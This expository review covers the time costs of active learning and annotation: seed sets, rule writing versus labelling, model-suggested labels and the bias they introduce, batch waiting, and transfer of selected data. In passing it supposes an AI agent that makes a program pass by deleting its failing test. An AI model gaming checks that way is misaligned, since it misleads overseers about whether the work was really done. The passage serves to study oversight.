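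This does not contradict the results for typical examples at small budgets. Chandra and colleagues planned to put 10% of each collection in the seed, which for CIFAR-10 means thousands of photographs, including hundreds from each category. A random seed of that size already covers the categories well. Hacohen and colleagues also recommend starting with typical images rather than hard ones.

The lead can last much longer for a rare category, as it did in Tomanek and colleagues' worst run, where it lasted 30,000 tokens. It is usually brief for a common category. In the same experiments, the seed hardly affected the learning curves for the more common type of entity.

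### What pretraining changes

A pretrained model has already learned from a large collection of text or images before anyone labels an example for the task. It therefore starts higher on the learning curve, and its first uncertainty estimates are based on more information. In Bae and colleagues' simulations with small budgets, margin sampling did slightly worse than random selection on all three image collections when the network was trained from scratch, by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. With pretrained networks, it did better than random selection on two other collections, by 1.0 and 1.8 points. Because the collections differ, pretraining may not be the only cause.

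The seed matters less when the network is pretrained, but covering the categories still matters. On the same two collections, UHerding beat random selection by 7.4 and 11.2 points at small budgets. A pretrained network can place photographs of the same kind of bird close together, but it still needs a label to connect the group with a category. Pretraining also helps people choose the seed, because methods such as TypiClust depend on good numerical descriptions of unlabelled examples.

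Random seeds can still make results vary. *Focusing on potential named entities during active label acquisition* (Sapcı, Kemik and colleagues, 2023) used a pretrained language model to represent each word for its entity tagger, but repeated every simulation with nine random seeds because the first model might affect how well a selection rule performed.

The first labelled examples can also be artificial. In *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation*, Schelb, Wittweiler and Revellio (2026) trained a model to link each reused word in a Latin text to its source in an earlier text and label the change. They generated the first training examples by copying, inflecting or replacing words in Latin passages, so they knew the right answers without asking an annotator.

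In a simulation, the model needed only 200 human-corrected examples, chosen by uncertainty, to match one trained on all the annotated examples in a collection of 1,490. The test was somewhat favourable, because annotators had produced the collection by correcting a model's suggestions in much the same way. Schelb and colleagues point out that artificial examples teach the form of the task but not the annotators' conventions, such as which spelling variants count as copies, so the model has to learn those from people's labels.

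### The starting point for supervising a language model

When people supervise a language model, the pretrained model, the first demonstrations and the first written guidelines are together analogous to the seed set, but none of these experiments varied demonstrations or guidelines.

The pretrained model largely determines where the learning curve starts. Demonstrations, which are replies that people write for the model to imitate, influence what the model produces next and therefore which replies people later compare or correct. If no demonstration covers, say, a user in a medical emergency, the model may answer such users in its usual cheerful style. When all of its replies share a fault, raters can choose the least bad one but have no way to show the model a good reply.

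Like the Latin annotators' conventions, guidelines determine what reviewers record. Suppose an AI agent makes a program pass its tests by deleting the failing test. If the guidelines cover only whether the tests passed, a reviewer may mark the work as a success. Selecting more examples to label will not correct this, because neither the guidelines nor the data include a category for this behaviour.

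The same probability calculation applies to agent records. If a failure occurs in one of every thousand records, reviewers would need to read about 3,000 random records for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes per record, that would take 500 hours. It would take less time to describe known failures in the guidelines, write a few examples of each by hand, and use those examples to search for more, much as Tsuruoka and colleagues did with RNA names. Reviewers would still have to find failures that nobody has thought of by chance.

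## Are rules, suggested labels or better tools a better use of the hours?

Suggested labels and shorter waits can save as much time as choosing better examples, while writing rules has helped mainly when people had less than an hour. In two timed trials from 2026, suggestions from a language model cut labelling time by 31% for restaurant reviews and about 62% for medical records. In the best live result, cost-aware selection saved 20.5% to 30.2%. These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Suggestions can also lead people to copy the model's mistakes.

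### Writing rules or labelling text

*Rule Writing or Annotation* (Ngai and Yarowsky, 2000) compared two ways of building a program that finds base noun phrases, which are noun phrases with no other noun phrase inside them, such as "The man" in "The man ran". Seven computer science graduate students labelled text, and 17 other computer science students wrote rules. One rule splits "New York Friday" into "New York" and "Friday". The program applies the rules in order, so each new rule works on the output of the earlier ones.

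Both groups started with the same 100 expert-labelled sentences. The annotators practised on up to 50 of them for about 15 minutes, then labelled ten batches of 50 new sentences. A committee of three models chose each batch by scoring how much the models disagreed about a sentence:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \bigl(1 - F(M_i, M_j)\bigr)$$

Here $F(M_i, M_j)$ is the F-measure of one model's marking when the other's counts as correct.

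| | Annotators | Rule writers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 17, with the best 6 in the comparison |
| Average time | 17 minutes per batch, or about 2.8 hours | 5 hours |
| Range | 8 to 30 minutes per batch | 1.5 to 9 hours |
| Labour cost per hour | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Computing cost per hour | $0.24 | $0.12 |

For the same amount of human time, the annotators' labels produced better programs on average than the rules did. The difference was statistically significant after 100 minutes (p < 0.02) and up to at least 2.5 hours (p < 0.05). After that, the rule writers' results varied too much for a firm conclusion. The comparison is almost the same in money, because 2.5 hours cost $30.60 for labelling and $30.30 for rules. These figures exclude the expert-labelled sentences and the software, which Ngai and Yarowsky treated as equal costs for both groups.

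The comparison favoured the rules because it included only the best six rule writers. But the annotators' programs had a head start because they could learn from the 100 expert sentences immediately. Every annotator also used active learning, so we can't tell from the trial whether ordinary labelling would have beaten the rules too. In a separate simulation, active learning needed about half as much text as labelling in order.

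The annotators' accuracy limited how accurate the trained programs became. On 100 test sentences, the annotators' F-measures ranged from 83.9 to 92.9, and each program scored close to the annotator who trained it. Better training for the weaker annotators might therefore have helped more than annotating more sentences.

Labels are also easier to build on than rules. Two people's labelled sentences can go into one training set, but two lists of interacting rules are hard to merge. People can reuse old labels with a better learning program, but they have to rewrite a rule list to improve it.

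### When a few minutes of rule writing pays

Rules do better when the target has a regular format and time is very short. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *How to Invest my Time*, studied this with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, such as "two to four digits in a row". Their method combines patterns with labels:

1. A person writes a loose pattern that catches nearly every possible match, and the program cuts out about 100 characters of text around each one.
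2. The person writes a stricter pattern, which labels these fragments automatically but with many mistakes. A neural network trains on the results.
3. The person labels some fragments by hand, and the network continues training on them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on five tasks. The strict patterns came mostly from websites and earlier papers, so the results don't include the time needed to write patterns. The table shows F-measures for whole entities.

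| Task | 100 random labels, no pattern | 100 random labels after a pattern | 1,000 random labels, no pattern | 1,000 random labels after a pattern | 1,000 uncertain labels after a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and times in news pages | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Dates in US Congress bills | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Email addresses | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
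| University course numbers | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Phone numbers | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Starting with a pattern made a large difference with 100 labels but very little with 1,000, by which point choosing uncertain fragments helped more.

To include writing time, the researchers gave computer science students 40 minutes per task to write a strict pattern and collected their drafts along the way. This part of the study covered only two tasks, news dates and course numbers. The researchers simulated the labelling with random fragments, at speeds measured when volunteers had labelled whole collections. The table gives the range of F-measures for the three students who wrote patterns for both tasks.

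| Task and total time | Pattern only | Five minutes on a pattern, then labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| News dates, 20 minutes | 0.00–0.46 | 0.00–0.42 | 0.04 |
| News dates, 40 minutes | 0.01–0.59 | 0.00–0.49 | 0.38 |
| News dates, 60 minutes | 0.01–0.59 | 0.00–0.61 | 0.65 |
| Course numbers, 10 minutes | 0.18–0.60 | 0.43–0.59 | 0.36 |
| Course numbers, 20 minutes | 0.19–0.68 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.65 |
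| Course numbers, 40 minutes | 0.19–0.70 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.76 |

With five minutes, writing a pattern alone worked better than labelling alone for course numbers. Labelling alone became the best choice somewhere between 20 and 40 minutes for course numbers, and between 40 and 60 minutes for news dates. Zhang and colleagues suggest spending a few minutes on a pattern for budgets under 40 minutes and possibly skipping it for longer ones.

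The advice is risky for any one person. One student's five-minute date pattern matched 34 fragments out of about 761,000. The network trained on it learned to mark almost nothing as a date, and another 55 minutes of labelling did not fix the problem. The same student's course-number pattern scored 0.59 after ten minutes of work and 0.34 after 40. It would be sensible to check a pattern on a few labelled fragments before training on its output.

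The timings also assume that the network trains instantly, but the first training run took 20 minutes to an hour on most tasks and almost two hours on news dates, longer than the budgets in the comparison. A faster computer would shorten the training, and people could keep labelling while it runs.

### When correcting is faster than labelling

Suppose labelling an item from scratch takes $f$ seconds, checking a label suggested by a model takes $c$ seconds, and fixing a wrong one takes another $k$ seconds. If a share $e$ of the suggestions is wrong, correcting is faster when

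$$c + e\,k < f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e < \frac{f-c}{k}$$

With $f = 4$, $c = 2$ and $k = 5$, suggestions save time if fewer than 40% are wrong. At an error rate of 15%, an item takes 2.75 seconds, a saving of 31%. At 60%, it takes 5 seconds, which is slower than labelling from scratch. Uncertainty sampling can push the error rate past the break-even point, which may be why the non-expert in the Uspanteko trial did badly when it was combined with suggestions.

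Suggested labels can become more useful as a project goes on. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a project on the grammar of medieval Latin documents, correcting a sentence took 2.57 minutes in the first round and 0.50 minutes in the ninth. The share of words that needed correction fell from 54% to roughly 14–18% by the fifth round and then levelled off. Practice may explain part of the speed-up. It may also explain part of the speed-up in *A Domain-Specific Curated Benchmark for Entity and Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026), where terminologists needed about 30 minutes per document without suggestions and 10 to 15 minutes on later documents with them.

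Four trials more directly compared the two ways of working. In *Markup* (Dobbie, Strafford and colleagues, 2021), people marked prescriptions in clinic letters. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers sorted conversations about vaccines and health by theme. In *AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked what restaurant reviewers liked and disliked. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians collected facts from patients' notes.

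| Trial | People | Time without suggestions | Time with suggestions | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobbie and colleagues | 4 | 47.7 minutes per 25 letters | 36.7 minutes | Agreement between annotators fell from 0.925 to 0.905 |
| Schroeder and colleagues | 410 | 54 seconds per quotation | 66 to 91 seconds | Labels moved towards the model's |
| Hellwig and colleagues | 8 | 34.8 seconds per review sentence | 24.2 seconds | Not measured |
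| Neuse and colleagues | 4 | 9.4 minutes per patient | 3.6 minutes | Accuracy rose from 68% to 89% |

Dobbie and colleagues report a time saving of 14.2%, but the times in their table imply 23%. They also write in one place that agreement rose, while the table shows a small fall. They describe the tool as active learning because it updates its suggestions as people work. But the annotators still went through every letter, so the trial measured the value of suggestions, not of choosing which letters to annotate. In a separate check by one annotator, feedback reduced the number of wrong suggestions on 25 letters from 106 to 50 and left the number of correct ones almost unchanged.

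The clinicians probably saved so much time because the model did the searching. A typical patient had well over 200 notes, and the program showed each value it found with the passage it came from. Finding the date of diagnosis took 65 seconds by hand and 13 with the program. There was no reliable difference for smoking history, which is easier to find.

Suggested labels may save little time when the main work is judgement. The crowd workers still had to read each quotation and decide which themes applied. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain why they were slower. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) likewise found only a small saving when annotators marked the situation a sentence describes and the role of each participant, and the suggestions needed many edits.

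### How suggestions change people's answers

Schroeder and colleagues had five people label each quotation. Without help, a majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. The unaided majority applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 quotations, while one assisted group applied it to 19.

Testing a model against labels influenced by its own suggestions makes it look better than it is. GPT-4's average F-measure was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. The assisted annotators failed simple attention checks no more often than the others, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The questions were subjective, and a suggestion may often have seemed reasonable enough to accept.

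Agreement between annotators won't reveal the problem, because they all see the same suggestions. The five annotators unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 38% when the program had already highlighted those labels.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work. A tool that takes one click to accept a label but four to change it will therefore collect more of the model's mistakes. Participants with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer errors.

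Missing suggestions are harder to notice than wrong ones. In the clinicians' trial, the reviewer could not see a value that the model had missed. Uncertainty sampling can also keep passing over a category, which is the missed-class effect. Missing suggestions can worsen this effect, because anyone who does open a sentence from that category will see no suggestion.

Errors of this kind can also get into the reference labels used for scoring. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) points out that if those labels share the model's omissions, a careful person who spots what the model missed will be marked wrong. Checking for this requires labels from people who did not rely on the model.

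Suggestions do not always distort labels. For *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists extracted facts from cancer reports by editing a model's draft, then redid 196 cases without the draft. Their agreement scores barely changed. They had seen the cases before, and agreement scores can miss errors that both pathologists make, but the result is plausible because much of the work was finding facts in a report. Suggestions have more room to influence annotators when the task is choosing the themes of a conversation.

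A simple precaution is to show suggestions only after the person has answered, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026). The suggestions still revealed some things the annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Answering first takes at least as long as labelling without help, so a large project might do it for only a sample. In the invented example above, labelling a random 10% of items from scratch and correcting suggestions for the rest would still save 28% of the time, and the 10% would show how far the suggestions were shifting people's answers.

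### Fewer clicks and less waiting

Offering several suggestions can reduce the number of corrections. *Reducing labeling effort for structured prediction tasks* (Culotta and McCallum, 2005) simulated people labelling names, addresses and other details in contact records. The program offered up to four complete labellings of each record. If none was right, the user could correct an item's label, and the program would work out what else had to change. For example, if the user marked "Stanley" as the first name in "Charles Stanley", the program would relabel "Charles" as the surname.

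With four versions, labelling 1,018 records took 2,325 actions, 22% fewer than the 2,963 needed when correcting only the model's best guess. That saving is relative to ordinary suggestions, not to labelling from scratch. With one version, the new method needed slightly more actions than the old one.

Choosing among four versions counts as one action, however long they take to read. The saving is about 0.6 actions per record. If an action takes three seconds, the saving disappears once reading the extra versions takes more than about two seconds per record. Culotta and McCallum acknowledge that they did not count reading time separately and that only a study with real users could settle the question.

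Waiting can cost more than clicking. If a label takes $s$ seconds, a batch has $B$ examples, and the program needs $W$ seconds to retrain and choose the next batch, a round takes $W + Bs$ seconds. If the program works while the person labels, a round takes only the longer of $W$ and $Bs$. Lourentzou, Gruhl and Welch (2018), in *Exploring the Efficiency of Batch Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Relation Extraction*, give the example of 5 seconds per label and 25 seconds of computing:

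| Batch size | Seconds per label if the person waits | Seconds per label if both work at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 6.25 | 5 |

Larger batches reduce accuracy somewhat. In simulations on ten tasks, Lourentzou and colleagues found that batches of five gave about 5% lower accuracy after 100 labels than choosing one example at a time. At the speeds in the table, those 100 labels would take 50 minutes one at a time, but just over eight minutes in batches of five with the program working in parallel.

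In parallel work, the program chooses each batch without the labels from the previous batch. Working this way made little difference to accuracy in the simulations and cut the total time by about half. Lourentzou and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the person busy, which in this example is five. A pause can be useful, though, as in Ngai and Yarowsky's experiment, where the three minutes between batches served as a rest.

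Large models make the wait much longer. Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *FAMIE*, trained a large language model on successive batches of about 242 sentences, and the annotator waited an average of 41.6 minutes per round, or about 17 hours over 25 rounds. Their solution, letting a small proxy model choose the sentences while the large one trains in the background, reduced the wait to 3.4 minutes per round, or 1.4 hours in total.

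A small model may be uncertain about different sentences from a large one, so Nguyen and colleagues trained their small proxy model on both the large model's predictions and the human labels. In a simulation using 10% of the data for English named entities, choosing sentences with the large model gave an F-measure of 90.3, compared with 90.1 for the proxy and 86.0 for random sampling. The gap between the large model and the proxy was wider for finding events in Chinese text, where the scores were 64.8, 61.3 and 48.4. Without training on the large model's predictions, the proxy often did no better than random sampling.

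The background training took about 32 minutes a round. An annotator would have to spend about eight seconds on each sentence for the training to finish in time. Tomanek and Hahn's students averaged about five seconds, so they would have needed larger batches or a faster computer.

A language model can also use new labels without retraining, so each new label can improve the next suggestion. Hellwig and colleagues place the ten most similar labelled examples in the model's instructions each time it makes a suggestion, which took under two seconds in their tests.

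### Written principles for AI systems

AI developers can similarly choose between paying people to compare thousands of replies and writing principles for a model to apply. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticises and rewrites its own replies using a list of principles. A model then judges which of two replies follows the principles better, and these judgements replace human comparisons about harmlessness. Anthropic still used human comparisons to train the model to be helpful.

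OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. The constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 gives reasons for many of its principles, to help the model in situations the writers did not foresee.

Like one of Zhang and colleagues' patterns, a principle can take a few minutes to write and produce labels for thousands of cases. For example, "Do not make a program pass its tests by deleting the tests" might replace many hours of marking AI agents' records one by one. But a badly worded principle can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times, as the student's date pattern did. People would need to label some cases themselves to find such mistakes.

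The switch from rules to labels at around 40 minutes in the extraction experiments cannot show when a developer should stop writing principles and start labelling. A regular expression matches the same text every time, but the effect of a principle depends on how a model interprets it. Dates and noun phrases also have agreed right answers, while people may disagree about whether a reply is harmful or a principle is good.

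A direct test could give several teams the same number of hours. Some would write and revise principles, some would compare replies, and some would do both. Other people, who had seen neither the principles nor the model's judgements, would then assess the resulting models on new cases. The hours would have to include discussing and testing each principle, which may take much longer than writing it.

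## Does selection still pay with pretrained language models?

Selection still helps pretrained language models on some tasks, but the gain is often small and hard to predict. It has been most consistent in named entity recognition and less so in text classification. In a 2026 simulation of translation with 100 labelled sentences, selected sentences did no better overall than random ones. Nearly all of these studies measure annotation effort in labels or words rather than time, so the gain would be even smaller if the selected examples take longer to label.

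### How much of the saving came from selection

Much of the optimism about active learning with neural networks goes back to simulations such as the one by Shen and colleagues, in which training on about a quarter of an English corpus was enough to reach 99% of the best F-measure. On a Chinese corpus, it took 30.1%. But these figures compare a selected part of a corpus with all of it. A model trained on a random quarter can also perform well, so selection itself must save less than three quarters of the annotation.

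In the same paper, a network trained on a random half of the English data had an F-measure of 85.1 out of 100. Training on the chosen quarter gave 99% of the best score, or about 86.0, so by this rough comparison it worked better than training on a random half. Selection also filled gaps in the training data. When the network had seen no newswire text, 367 of the 1,000 sentences it ranked highest were newswire, compared with 217 when it had trained on a random half of the corpus.

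*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) found a much smaller gain on the same English corpus, also in simulation. Trained on 20% of the pool, a neural network scored 84.9 with sentences it had chosen and 84.6 with random ones.

### When another model inherits the data

Lowell and colleagues also asked what happens when a project replaces the model that chose the examples. Labels are expensive and people keep them for years, while better models appear often. An example near one model's boundary between categories may be easy for the next model, which would then learn little from it. The new model also trains on a skewed sample, because the chosen examples have a different mix from the pool.

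The text classification experiments used a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, and two neural networks, one convolutional and one recurrent. The four datasets contained film reviews, product reviews, questions sorted by topic, and statements labelled objective or subjective. Each model started with a random 2.5% of the pool and selected further examples by uncertainty or by committee. The neural networks also used BALD, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off and picks the examples on which its predictions vary most.

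The researchers then trained each model on each chosen set and compared it with the same model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. They averaged the results of ten runs and reported accuracy at 10% and 20% of the pool.

| Who chose the examples | Chosen examples beat random ones |
|---|---|
| The model that learned from them | 39 of 64 comparisons (60.9%) |
| A different model | 48 of 128 comparisons (37.5%) |

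Even the result in the first row depends heavily on one collection. Active learning won all 16 comparisons on the collection of objective and subjective statements, but only 23 of the other 48, about what you would expect by chance. At least one selection rule beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of model, collection and amount of data, but a real project has to choose its rule beforehand and cannot count on choosing one that does.

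Some of the losses were large. When trained on 20% of the product reviews, the convolutional network was 74.1% accurate if the reviews were chosen at random, 74.9% if they were chosen by a committee of convolutional networks, and 65.2% if they were chosen by a committee of recurrent networks.

Results were better for named entity recognition. The table gives F-measures for models trained on 10% of the pool, chosen by uncertainty per word. The older model is a conditional random field, the type that MITRE used.

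| Model and corpus | Random sentences | Chosen by the same model | Chosen by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, CoNLL-2003 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Neural network, CoNLL-2003 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| Older model, OntoNotes | 73.8 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Neural network, OntoNotes | 82.6 | 83.1 | 83.1 |

Most of the gain from selection remained when the model changed, probably because a sentence full of names is useful to any tagger, although such sentences also take people longer to label. The table also shows that selection matters much less than a better model. Choosing sentences added at most 1.7 points, while moving from the older model to the neural network, with the same number of random sentences, added 9 points on one corpus and 18 on the other. If selection makes the data less useful to the next model, the loss can easily exceed the original gain.

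The same could happen with human oversight data. If reviewers spend a month on the records that most confuse the current version of an AI agent, the next version may handle those cases easily and fail on others that nobody has reviewed.

A team usually can't find out afterwards whether selection helped. *Annotated Job Ads with Named Entity Recognition* (Stollenwerk, Fastlund and colleagues, 2023) describes a live project in which five people annotated 260 Swedish job advertisements. The team first simulated active learning on public Swedish data, saw a modest benefit and adopted uncertainty sampling. To check whether it had worked on the advertisements, they would have had to annotate a second, randomly selected set under the same conditions.

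### Transfer between pretrained models

The models that Lowell and colleagues tested came before today's pretrained language models, which may have difficulty with more of the same texts. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the test with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. In their simulation, each model chose 50 texts per round, up to a total of 1,500, and the other two then trained on its choices. The simulation used four English text collections and 20 different seed sets for each combination.

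Besides entropy, the study tested core-set selection, which picks the texts least like those already labelled, and BADGE, which looks for texts the model is uncertain about for different reasons. It compared each method's area under the learning curve with that of random sampling, once for the whole curve and once from 500 labels onward.

| Selection rule | Whole curve: better / no clear difference / worse | From 500 labels: better / no clear difference / worse |
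|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 10 / 3 / 11 | 19 / 2 / 3 |
| Core-set | 10 / 10 / 4 | 16 / 6 / 2 |
| BADGE | 20 / 2 / 2 | 21 / 3 / 0 |
| All three | 40 / 15 / 17 | 56 / 11 / 5 |

With 500 or more labels, the data a model selected helped that same model in 92% of cases and a different model in 78%. Training a different model on the selected data is therefore much less risky than it was in the earlier study, but it still loses some of the benefit.

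Jelenić and colleagues suspect that entropy does badly at first because it picks many similar texts from one part of the boundary between categories, and each model starts in a different part. BADGE picks from along the whole boundary, which is in roughly the same place for all three models. To test whether similar batches transfer better, they matched each text in one model's batch with the most similar text in another's and measured the distance between them. Smaller distances went with better transfer on every collection, but the correlations were weak, between −0.11 and −0.38. The selection rule affected this distance more than the choice of models did.

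A team that expects to change models would therefore do well to select examples for both uncertainty and variety, and to collect at least several hundred labels. However, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are similar, so the result may not hold for a much larger model that generates text.

A little evidence suggests that selection still helps with pretrained language models. *An Active Learning Framework for Inclusive Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reused actively chosen data to train two other models, including Mistral 7B. On the task of writing replies to hateful posts, Mistral's score rose from 85.8% with standard training to 89.3%. The improvement was smaller when the models rewrote offensive text, a task they already did well.

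### Why there may be less left to gain

A pretrained model starts higher on the learning curve, so any selection rule has less room to improve it. *Towards Efficient Active Learning in NLP via Pretrained Representations* (2024) reports simulations on five text collections, with BERT and RoBERTa fully retrained in every round. Only one of the seven selection rules consistently beat random sampling.

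Translation should suit active learning, because a specialist may charge up to $5 per sentence. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) simulated active learning with three pretrained models translating from English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino. The largest model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They used each of six selection rules to pick 100 sentences from a pool of 10,000, which gave 54 combinations of rule, model and language.

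The chosen sentences were significantly better than random ones in 7 of the 54 combinations, by less than two points on a 100-point scale. Each combination had only three runs, so a result counted as significant when all three runs with chosen sentences beat all three random ones. That happens by luck one time in 20, or in about three of 54 combinations. The chosen sentences had a higher average score than random ones in half of the 54. Results with 500 sentences were similar.

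To find out why, Flores and colleagues trained a model on each of 100 random sets of 100 sentences. Eleven measures of how uncertain the model was about each set and how varied the set was together explained at most 15% of the variation in translation quality. Eleven meaningless measures would explain about 11% of the variation among 100 results by chance, so the selection rules relied on measures with little or no useful information.

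The order in which a model saw the sentences affected its performance more than the choice of sentences. Models also improved more from sentences they already translated fairly well, but most selection rules picked sentences that the models translated poorly or moderately well. In the Filipino tests, a model sometimes correctly translated words that were absent from its training sentences and mistranslated others that appeared in them. It apparently relied more on its pretraining than on the 100 examples.

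These results cover one task and very few labels. In the simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, choosing which sentences to label still clearly helped a pretrained model learn to mark English named entities. But the literature offers little guidance on which selection strategy to use in a new project. *Scoping Review of Active Learning Strategies and their Evaluation Environments* (Kohl, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found 106 strategies in 62 papers on entity recognition, and only 13 of those papers reported how long their methods took to run.

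### Results with real crowd labels

In the 2026 crowd-label study, Totakura and colleagues tested whether selection still helps when the labels contain real human mistakes. They trained BERT on 500 correctly labelled texts from each collection, then added crowd labels over ten rounds from a pool of 2,500. Each round had a budget of 100 units, and a label cost between 1 and 10 units, with higher prices for more accurate workers. These prices were invented for the simulation. The workers were actually paid a flat four cents per text.

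Four of the eight methods sent each text to a random worker, two tried to find the best worker for each text, and two could ask several workers about the same text.

| Method | Who labels each text | Computing time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A random worker | 2–6 seconds |
| Entropy | A random worker | 13–19 seconds |
| BADGE | A random worker | 24–28 seconds |
| Core-set | A random worker | 36–37 seconds |
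| Incremental | Several workers | 27–33 seconds |
| ActiveLab | Several workers | 81–107 seconds |
| CEAL | The best worker for the text | 13–24 minutes |
| ImpOr | The best worker for the text | 22–37 minutes |

According to the instructions given to workers, labeling 3,000 texts should take 20 to 25 hours, or 24 to 30 seconds per text. At that rate, a worker would label a round of 20 texts in 8 to 10 minutes, which is less time than CEAL and ImpOr took to choose them.

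The extra computing did not reliably improve results. On consumer complaints, the paper states that every method significantly beat random sampling, but its own test gives p = 0.47 for entropy. ActiveLab did very well there. On film plots, Incremental clearly beat random sampling (p = 0.01), while ImpOr came last. On news stories, ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr did best. Their lead over random sampling was significant at three of the four budgets tested, but not at 100 units per round (p between 0.08 and 0.13).

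Accuracy on the news stories hardly changed during the ten rounds, whichever method chose the texts. When the researchers started ActiveLab with 50 or 100 correct labels instead of 500, its accuracy did rise. BERT had apparently learned most of what it could about the task from the first 500 labels.

### What practitioners do

Many projects avoid active learning, which is understandable given such mixed results. From December 2024 to January 2025, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues surveyed 144 people who work on language technology for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025). Of the 120 who had used some computational method to cope with a shortage of labels, 63 (53%) had tried active learning. That share is probably too high for the field, because the researchers had emailed hundreds of people who had published on active learning. It falls to 40% without the respondents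 recruited through those emails.

The 57 people who had used other methods gave these reasons for not using active learning, and could choose more than one:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Not enough expertise | 49% |
| Too much work to set up | 37% |
| No suitable tool that they knew of | 32% |
| Had never heard of it | 25% |
| Not convinced that it would reduce costs | 25% |
| Could not estimate the saving in advance | 21% |

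The paper's text gives 14% and 12% for the last two reasons, but these are the numbers of people.

Among the 63 users, the most common difficulties were examples that are hard to label (59%) and coordinating several annotators (56%). Uncertainty sampling tends to pick hard examples, so it partly causes the first difficulty.

The survey also covered 33 projects with human annotators that had started since 2020. Twenty of them used smaller language models such as BERT, and only two used large ones. Uncertainty sampling was the most common selection rule. Of the 33 respondents, 28 said they would use active learning again. Two thirds called it effective, but this is their impression, and few projects label a random set for comparison.

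Of the 63 users surveyed, 32 said they would wait ten hours or more between rounds, and only six wanted to wait less than a minute. In Löffler and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people disliked waiting six seconds. The difference may be because most of the survey's respondents organise or build such projects. Annotators can go home during a ten-hour wait, but they have to be paid during a wait of a few seconds or minutes, so a long break may cost less than a short one if the project has no pressing deadline.

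### When a language model can label everything

Active learning is designed for settings where labels are scarce, but a language model can now label a whole collection cheaply. A project can have people label texts chosen by active learning or at random, or have a language model label all of them. Chatbot developers face a similar choice when an AI judge can compare replies.

At the crowd workers' rate of four cents per label, $120 buys 3,000 human labels. Suppose a language model costs 0.2 cents per text. It could label 10,000 texts for $20, leaving $100 for 2,500 human labels. At prices like these, a project can afford both, and the main question is which texts people should look at.

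Choosing by the model's uncertainty could direct people to its mistakes. Let $e_a$ be the share of wrong labels among the chosen texts and $t_a$ the time needed to check one, with $e_r$ and $t_r$ for random texts. People find more mistakes per hour in the chosen texts when

$$\frac{e_a}{e_r} > \frac{t_a}{t_r}$$

Suppose the model mislabels 10% of the 10,000 texts, and people have time to check 500 random ones. They will correct about 50 labels. If 40% of the texts selected for checking are mislabeled but each takes twice as long to check, people will get through 250 and correct 100. Selection doubles the number of corrections, but 9.0% of the collection is still mislabeled, compared with 9.5% after random checking. Rewriting the model's instructions could correct many more labels at once.

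Checking uncertain labels will also miss the model's confident mistakes, which can be common when the task is subjective. In the trial by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's output often differed from the themes that people chose without help. Romberg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baumann and colleagues in which language-model labels led to wrong statistical conclusions in over a third of cases. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a project would still need some independent human labels to find out how many.

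Totakura and colleagues compared human and machine annotators directly, but they did not equalise costs or use large language models. They replaced the crowd workers with ten conventional classifiers, which were between 56% and 83% accurate on the news stories. With these labels, the accuracy of most methods stayed level or fell. ActiveLab peaked at 88.3%, compared with over 89% when people did the labelling.

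They conclude that machine labels can make active learning less effective, but the comparison is confounded. With ImpOr, for example, accuracy started at about 87% in the machine-label runs and 88.6% in the human-label runs, so part of the gap existed before any method had chosen a text. The ten classifiers had also trained on the same 500 texts as BERT, so their labels gave it little new information. A large language model has trained on far more text, so its labels could add information that BERT lacks.

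## Does choosing the comparisons people judge help to train language models?

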